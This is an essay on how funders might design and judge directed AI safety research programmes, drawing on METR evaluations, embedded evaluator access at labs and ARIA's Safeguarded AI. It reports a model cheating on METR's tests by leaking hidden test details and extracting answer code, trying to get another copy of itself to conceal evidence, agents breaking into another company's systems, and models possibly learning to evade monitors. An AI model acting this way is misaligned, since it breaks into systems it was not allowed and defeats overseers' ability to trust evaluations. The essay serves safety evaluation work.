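A health ministry can count stillbirths before and after a programme and see whether the number has halved. Much AI safety research aims to prevent events that have not happened, such as a highly capable system escaping its developer's control and causing irreversible damage. If no such event occurs during a programme, the funder can't tell whether the research prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway.

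Smaller incidents do happen. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI, called this one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Researchers could study these incidents the way hospitals study near misses, but how many they find depends on how hard companies look for them.

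Testing has a similar limit. If a team runs 1,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a company running a million sessions a day could expect about 3,000 dangerous ones, even if the tests perfectly matched real use.

A model's abilities ought to be easier to measure than its safety, but those measurements can also depend on how the tester scores the results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. It records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model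 put code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

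Scoring rules matter in medicine too, as In Utero's condition about early deliveries shows, but a pregnancy does not adapt to the endpoint researchers choose. Developers train AI models to score well, and a model may do so in ways the testers never intended.

Health programmes can treat a fall in stillbirths as good news, but a fall in an AI model's recorded misbehaviour can be a bad sign. This makes safety harder to measure than ability. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

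The best reply is that researchers can test narrower properties. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, sets out four questions that it will investigate at OpenAI:

- Does training reward a model for subverting its own safeguards?
- Can tests provoke that behaviour?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses the model internally?
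- Could anyone detect the reasoning behind it?

These questions are much more precise than "is the model safe?". A yes is more informative than a no, because one clear example proves that tests can provoke subversion, while a hundred failed attempts do not rule it out.

Monitors, the systems that watch AI agents for bad behaviour, are easier to test. Researchers can plant known sabotage among ordinary work, then count how much the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. A pre-eclampsia blood test is evaluated the same way, and a programme manager could easily base a go/no-go milestone on the results.

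An AI safety programme can have testable goals, and some would be clearer than Leap's goals for early childhood. But while doctors can eventually check a blood test against what happens to mothers and babies, nobody can check a monitor's score against a set of catastrophes. The score measures only how well the monitor catches the kinds of sabotage that the testers thought of.

### Three years of doublings

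The placenta will work the same way in 2029 as it did in 2026, so a three-year programme on stillbirth can study the same subject throughout. Frontier models will have changed a great deal by then. METR found that the time horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but in January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

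Starting from one working week, and assuming 50 working weeks a year, three years of growth would look like this:

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | Task length at the end, in human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35 times | 8 months |
| 4 months | 9 | 512 times | 10 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,024 times | 20 years |
| 89 days | 12.3 | About 5,000 times | 100 years |

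One person can check a week of a model's work fairly thoroughly but not ten years of it, so a supervision method that works in 2026 may not work in 2029. Dugan and Gabriel's warning about losing two weeks applies even more strongly here, because if models' time horizons double every four months, they would grow by about 8% in that time.

The table's figures are much less certain than they look. The last row is more than 100 times the first, although both rest on METR's estimates, because a small error in the doubling time compounds over three years. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. When it changed its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

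People also tend to read too much into a time horizon. A horizon 512 times as long does not make a model 512 times as dangerous. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model can run. It also refers to tasks on which the model fails half the time, which would be unacceptable in most jobs.

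The technology writer Ramez Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that testers prefer tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's chart would predict. Naam's data cover only a few months and two companies, but he is probably right that the chart exaggerates what models can do in an ordinary office. The problem remains for a funder, because even if horizons doubled only once a year, they would be eight times as long after three years.

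Speed also helps researchers. An In Utero team has to wait months for each pregnancy to end, whereas a team testing an AI monitor can often repeat its experiment in days and run it on every important new model. A medical team would usually finish at most one trial in three years. No AI safety method should need sixteen years, as the *Wolbachia* mosquitoes did, to show whether it works on the models then in use.

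METR's chart has lasted through several years of rapid change because METR keeps adding longer tasks. It added some in January and again in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. A grant that covered only the first version would have paid for a tool that soon went out of date.

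### Who can study a frontier model

A handful of companies own the most capable models and decide who can examine them. Anyone can pay to use the released versions, but outsiders normally can't see the weights, the training data or the unreleased models companies use internally. Researchers who want to study stillbirth need a hospital's permission and the patients' consent, but if one hospital refuses, they can ask another.

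Until recently, outside testers usually saw only a finished model, shortly before its release, which is often too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

Access improved during 2026, at least for a few organisations. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual guardrails and let it read the model's raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI reviewed METR's post and had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warned the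 public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

In October Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers and office space, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Newer evaluators have less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

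OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from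 publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Researchers who are allowed to see evidence may also not be allowed to publish it. In a separate project, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research, and wrote a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.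 That is a serious argument, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. The argument also has no real counterpart in stillbirth research, where everyone gains if other teams copy a discovery.

The companies also choose who gets this access and mostly use it to have their own models checked, so a funder can't secure it for a university team by awarding a grant. Researchers who do get access may also find it hard to work elsewhere. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that the companies had discussed barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

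Open-weight models are the best solution to this problem. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can look inside the model, retrain it, or plant a hidden behaviour in it to see whether a detector finds it. Researchers can publish their results without anyone's approval. For much of the research in the Schmidt Sciences agenda, such as testing whether a probe can detect deception, this freedom is more useful than restricted access to a better model.

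But the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and a method that works on open models may fail on closed ones. Researchers also can't learn from open weights how well a company monitors its own agents, which was part of the problem in the Hugging Face case. Outside researchers can therefore develop and compare methods without the companies' help, but they need it to find out whether a method works where the danger is greatest.

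Health funders have also depended on companies, as Leap did on IBM's quantum computers in Q4Bio. IBM stood to gain if the teams succeeded, whereas an AI developer may gain little if a grantee finds a serious fault in its model.

### No trial, and no committed buyer

AI safety has a clear advantage over medicine in getting new methods adopted. Once researchers have a promising blood test, they still need a large trial, a regulator's approval and a health service willing to pay. An AI developer can try a new safety method on its next model without asking anyone. If four or five companies adopted the method, it would cover most of the world's frontier models, while Uzima has to convince several governments and then reach thousands of clinics.

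Clinical trials also stop bad products. Without an equivalent trial, an AI monitor that misses the most dangerous behaviour could spread through the industry as fast as a good one, and staff who trusted it might supervise their models less carefully.

A bigger drawback is that none of these companies has to adopt anything, and there are few other customers if they refuse. Laws have done little to change this so far. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic supported transparency legislation in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Lawfare notes that SB 53 and RAISE set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. They therefore cover the companies that matter most. But a company that has to disclose its safety practices can comply by describing mediocre ones. It has some reason to want better methods, since rivals and journalists will read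 its disclosures, but no duty to use them.

Mandatory testing would create much stronger demand. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified outsiders to test frontier models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency that can block any that fail. He compares this to aircraft inspection. Under such a law, every developer would need tests that the agency trusted, so anyone who had already built good ones would have customers immediately. Until a government passes such a law, researchers can only hope that companies will be interested in their tests.

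The companies' own safety frameworks already create some demand. Anthropic has set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and has to judge whether its models have reached them. In May METR (2026) reviewed one of these judgements and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample and questions were too weak to show much. In its review of the next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

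Anthropic clearly needs a better way to measure this, and a grantee who developed one would have a named user with an urgent problem, which few of Leap's teams had. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the line. It isn't obliged to accept METR's view, and it might not welcome the results of a more accurate measure.

Political pressure has had more visible effects. In September the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent evaluators. OpenAI cites that promise as one reason for its new assessments. The accord creates work for evaluators but does not commit companies to act on the findings. The California lawsuit could matter more in the long run, because a company that expects to defend its safety practices in court has a reason to adopt the best ones available.

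There is also commercial demand for some kinds of research. Goodfire makes tools for examining the inside of a model, and OpenAI's own researchers will use its findings. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. If the report is accurate, developers will pay a great deal for interpretability. But they have a commercial reason to want it, because a tool that explains what a model has learned also helps to fix ordinary faults in training. A method that made a model safer but slower or less useful would be harder to sell.

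### Research that the companies automate

Some people think developers will soon automate so much research that a grant programme could not keep up. The best evidence comes from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw no strong evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress in the next twelve months.

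If this pace continued, a three-year programme would span about six years of progress at the old rate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance work on alignment by March 2028, about fifteen months into a programme that started at the end of 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully develops its own successors less than a year away.

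METR is much less sure about the size of the effect. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, which would change the six years to anything from four to nine. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People still direct the research, and AI mainly assists them.

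Even a real doubling might not extend to safety research. Developers can train models efficiently on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as code and mathematics. In METR's November tests, models also had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is a large part of AI safety. This is one test, and later models may do better, but for now automation seems likely to speed up work on making models more capable before it speeds up work on checking whether they are safe. That would make outside safety research more urgent.

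Automated safety research would also need checking by someone other than the system that produced it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests and tried to hide evidence of its misbehaviour, so a later model's assurance that its successor is safe would be weak evidence on its own. Outside researchers could also use AI tools to do this checking, although AI companies have more computing power and earlier access to the best models.

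Well-specified technical work, such as making an existing monitor cheaper or faster, is most at risk of being overtaken, because a company's AI systems could soon do it in a fraction of the time. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy DARPA, since it is also the work for which a manager can most easily write a go/no-go milestone.

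## What a directed AI safety programme can take from these cases

AI companies have already overtaken part of Safeguarded AI, a directed safety programme that the British government's ARIA runs with £59 million of public money. ARIA openly draws on the ARPA model. Its *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that the agency's programme directors usually serve three years, set clear technical goals and redirect teams when they need to. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to run a programme at DARPA.

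### Safeguarded AI

In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of the programme he then directed, Dalrymple (2024) proposed seeking mathematical guarantees of safety because users may ask questions that safety testers never tried. AI systems would help experts build a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and people would check the model and agree on what counted as safe. AI would then search for a proof that a given controller kept the chance of harm below a set limit. A short, simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

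He split the work into three technical areas, each of which was meant to refute a sceptical claim:

- Tools: nobody can define safety in the real world precisely enough for a proof.
- Machine learning: even if they could, an AI system that met the definition would not be competitive.
- Applications: even if it were competitive, nobody would use it.

By its end, the programme was supposed to show an AI system outperforming existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. Dalrymple also hoped that governments and companies might agree to use powerful AI only with safety guarantees if they came to believe that such AI was less than 15 years away and would earn at least 5% of what unrestricted AI could.

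ARIA dropped the machine-learning area first. It had planned to award one organisation an £18 million grant to host all of that research (ARIA, 2025). Before choosing, it paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues, shortly before the final deadline, that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One colleague suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. Every leading model of the previous year had been better than Dalrymple expected, and he now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce.

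ARIA then changed the applications area. Nine teams had won funding in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish but cancelled the planned second phase. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android phones and other devices.

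In spring 2026, Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to the tools and gives up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Dalrymple says the tools are on course to be usable by then.

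### What ARIA's changes show

ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that relied most on a forecast of what AI companies would not do themselves. It kept the tools because they benefit from the companies' progress. A proof checker becomes more useful as models get better at finding proofs, but a specially trained model loses its advantage as ordinary models catch up. A funder choosing a technical approach could ask whether that approach would become more or less useful after two more generations of models.

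ARIA lost little by stopping because it had not yet awarded the main grant, though the applicants lost months of work. If it had signed the grant a few months earlier, it would have had one new organisation, with staff and a board, set up solely to pursue the abandoned route, and no rival team to move the money to.

The change also makes the programme harder to judge. In 2024 ARIA set a goal that it could have missed. It still names grid balancing as a possible demonstration, but most of its new funding for applications goes to cybersecurity, where the test of success is different. The change was probably right, though the evidence for that comes from the people who made the decision. By the end of 2027 outsiders will be able to see what the new projects achieved, but not whether the original plan would have worked.

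### An invented programme

The programme described from here on is an invented example. It costs $50 million over three years, like a typical Wellcome Leap programme. Its teams build tests that predict, before a developer releases a model, how often the model will act outside the authority people gave it. For example, an agent might use a password nobody gave it or delete files its user had asked it to leave alone. Agents already do such things, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so people can count the cases.

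The goal is for at least one team's test to predict the rate of such actions in a model's first 60 days of real use. By the end of the third year, its predictions must be within a factor of three of the true rate for at least eight of ten new models. They must also be more accurate than assuming that each model will behave like its predecessor. The second condition follows Q4Bio, which compared quantum computers with ordinary ones.

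A test that got each model right half the time would have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing this exam by luck, and a test that was right 90% of the time would have a 93% chance of passing. Luck would matter somewhat more in practice because models from the same developer resemble one another.

The goal is to predict the rate, not to lower it, because a developer could lower the recorded rate by training a model that hides its actions better. In Utero's condition about early deliveries shows how a simple target can similarly reward the wrong behaviour. Predicting the rate also partly answers Dalrymple's objection that no set of test questions can cover everything users will do, since the programme would find out how much that matters by comparing the tests with real use.

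Somebody then has to measure the true rate. Suppose a model oversteps in one session out of 1,000. Reviewers who read 30,000 randomly chosen sessions would find about 30 cases, which would place the true rate between roughly 0.7 and 1.4 per 1,000. That is precise enough to judge a prediction that may be wrong by a factor of three. At five minutes a session, the reading would take 2,500 hours per model. At $100 an hour, reviewing ten models would cost $2.5 million. Long sessions would take more time, and reviewers would need software to find the relevant steps.

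If reviewers found no cases, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. The programme therefore could not check predictions about very rare actions, which may include the most dangerous ones.

### The hidden exam

An independent tester runs the exams and gets $12 million, or 24% of the budget, about the same share that IARPA spends on testing. Teams can practise on public examples but never see the exam material, and they must submit each prediction before the tester measures the true rate.

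The developers do not see the material either, because they could train their models on it. The tester therefore runs the finished tests for the developers and regularly replaces the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden answers in some of METR's tasks, so the tester also has to keep the material away from the models.

ARIA's cybersecurity projects have a similar arrangement. In each eight-week cycle, one central red team attacks every other team's system and writes a report, according to the call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). ARIA set aside £2 million to £3 million for the red team at the outset, and no organisation can be both attacker and builder.

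For the first exam, the tester secretly retrains open-weight models to overstep and measures how often they do so, much as Schmidt Sciences once planned to do with deception. This lets the programme drop weak teams before any developer has to share data. Later exams use only models created after the teams began that phase, much as METR keeps adding new tasks.

### Milestones and money

There is an exam every nine months:

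| Month | Exam | Teams in this phase | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Retrained open-weight models, within a factor of ten | 8 | $1.25M |
| 18 | Newly released models, within a factor of five | 5 | $2M |
| 27 | Models not yet released, within a factor of three | 3 | $2.5M |
| 36 | Eight of ten new models, within a factor of three | 2 | $2.5M |

The hypothetical teams would get $32.5 million in total, with $8.25 million going to a team that stays to the end. After the tester's share, the remaining $5.5 million would pay for an evaluation ($1.5 million), two years of upkeep for the finished test ($2.5 million) and the manager's office ($1.5 million). ARIA expects to pay its cybersecurity teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million for 10 to 15 months, with two to four people in each team and up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. The hypothetical teams would get less than that at first, when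 they only need to show that an idea works.

Only 31% of the teams' money goes out before the first cut, compared with nearly half of Q4Bio's research budget. If no team passes at month 18, the programme ends and the funder keeps the remaining $12.5 million meant for teams. Two teams remain in the last phase so that one team's failure isn't mistaken for a failure of the method, a safeguard that Speculative Technologies can't always afford.

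Dugan and Gabriel expect the mixture of teams to change during a programme, but the *Wolbachia* project shows that a good team may also need to abandon its original plan. The exams here measure only accuracy, so a team can replace its whole approach between them without asking permission.

At each exam, the manager can also keep one team that failed, provided the manager publishes the reasons. Some projects that ARPA-E rated red later recovered, so a single bad result is a weak reason to drop a team that has a plausible explanation for it.

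Teams can also tell the manager about their problems because somebody else scores the exam. Schmidt Sciences' grantees can do the same in meetings that don't count as evaluations.

### A user who signs first

Before the funder invites proposals, at least two developers sign an agreement to let the tester run the exams on unreleased models and to give reviewers sessions from their own staff and from customers who consent. They also agree that if a test passes the final exam, they will use it before each major release for two years and publish the score. None of the six funders is known to have had such an agreement.

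The manager first has to ask developers how accurate a prediction would have to be to make them delay a release. The Gates Foundation never asked the equivalent question about vaccines and refrigerators. If developers say they would change their plans only for a prediction within a factor of two, the programme should not aim for a factor of three. If they say no prediction would change their plans, the funder should not start the programme.

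Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests frontier models, could be a second user of the test. In October 2026 the government planned to give the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute could use the test even if a developer later lost interest, but it would need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

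### The manager and the evaluator

One named manager chooses the teams. The foundation's board agrees in writing that it can dismiss the manager but not reverse decisions about individual teams, because HSARPA's managers had powers on paper that their department would not let them use. The manager has a deputy from the first day, because Leap's board worried about depending on so few people. When ARIA changed directors halfway through, it kept its understanding of the work because the new director, Ammann, already knew it.

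The funder hires an outside evaluator before it selects any teams, and the contract guarantees publication. Moore's evaluators had to work with goals that nobody had defined clearly. This evaluator has three jobs:

- Ask outside reviewers to score every proposal, keep the scores, and follow up the rejected teams. The manager is free to ignore the scores, as at ARPA-E.
- Run the best existing test on the same models throughout, to show how much accuracy the teams added.
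- Return two years after the programme ends to find out whether any developer delayed or changed a release because of a prediction.

With only eight funded teams, the second job will be more informative than the first. Companies and other researchers will keep improving their own tests, so the programme should get credit only for doing better than they do.

### Where the precedents conflict

The Simons Foundation leaves direction to the scientists, while Leap gives it to a programme director. Which model suits this programme depends on whether people agree about what it means for an agent to act "outside its authority". For example, if a user asks an agent to fix a program and it also upgrades a shared library, reasonable people might disagree about whether it overstepped.

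The funder can check this cheaply before committing $50 million by giving the same 200 sessions to several reviewers and seeing how often they agree. If they disagree about a third of the sessions, the exam would lock in an arbitrary definition for three years. The money would then be better spent on a Simons-style group with up to $2 million a year and the freedom to work out what the question should be. The drawback is that developers will release several more generations of models in the meantime, but a precise measurement of the wrong thing could mislead them about all of those models.

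ARIA's experience supports changing a goal when necessary, while Q4Bio's shows the value of keeping one. ARIA dropped its plan when the facts changed, which probably saved money. Because Leap set targets for Q4Bio in 2023, it was clear three years later that the programme had missed them. ARIA's teams now work in eight-week cycles, after which each team picks a new target with the programme's staff. This keeps the work up to date but makes it hard to tell whether a team has failed. The invented programme keeps the same question as the models change. If the manager decides that the question is wrong, the tester should score the teams against the original goal before the funder announces a new one.

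A third conflict is between involving users early and keeping the test independent. In Utero probably suffered from involving health services too late, but a developer that helps design a test of its own models has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The invented programme lets developers say how accurate the test must be but gives them no part in choosing teams, writing exam questions or scoring. Some developers may refuse these terms, leaving the funder to choose between a weaker agreement and no programme.

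### When a directed programme is the wrong tool

As ARIA discovered, a foundation should not direct work that AI companies will do anyway before the programme ends. Tests of the companies' own models are partly an exception. A company could build a good test, but outsiders would have little reason to trust a favourable result if the company ran and scored the test itself.

A directed programme is also the wrong tool when nobody can describe a result that would count as failure. Nobody can yet test whether people could control AI systems far more capable than any that exist, and a manager who tried would end up rewarding progress on a proxy. Loose grants suit such questions better, because a funder that supports many approaches is less likely to miss the one that turns out to matter. Britain's Alignment Project, for example, has spread its first grants across eight countries, according to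 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Some useful research has no willing user. A study of whether AI companies are gaining too much power would not get far if those companies had to sign an adoption agreement. A foundation can still pay for such a study, but it should drop that requirement, choose independent scholars and let them publish freely.

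The ARPA model also needs enough teams that the manager can drop some. The invented programme starts with eight and drops three after nine months. If only four groups in the world could do the work, ending one contract would remove a quarter of the field, and the manager would rarely dare. In that case, a better first step would be to train and support more people, as Moore did in quantum materials.

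Finally, a funder should be honest about whether it would ever end a team's funding early, since even ARPA-E rarely does. If a foundation's board would overrule the first such decision, the foundation should make ordinary grants with a fixed end date. Teams soon learn to ignore milestones that have no consequences, but they still have to spend time reporting on them.
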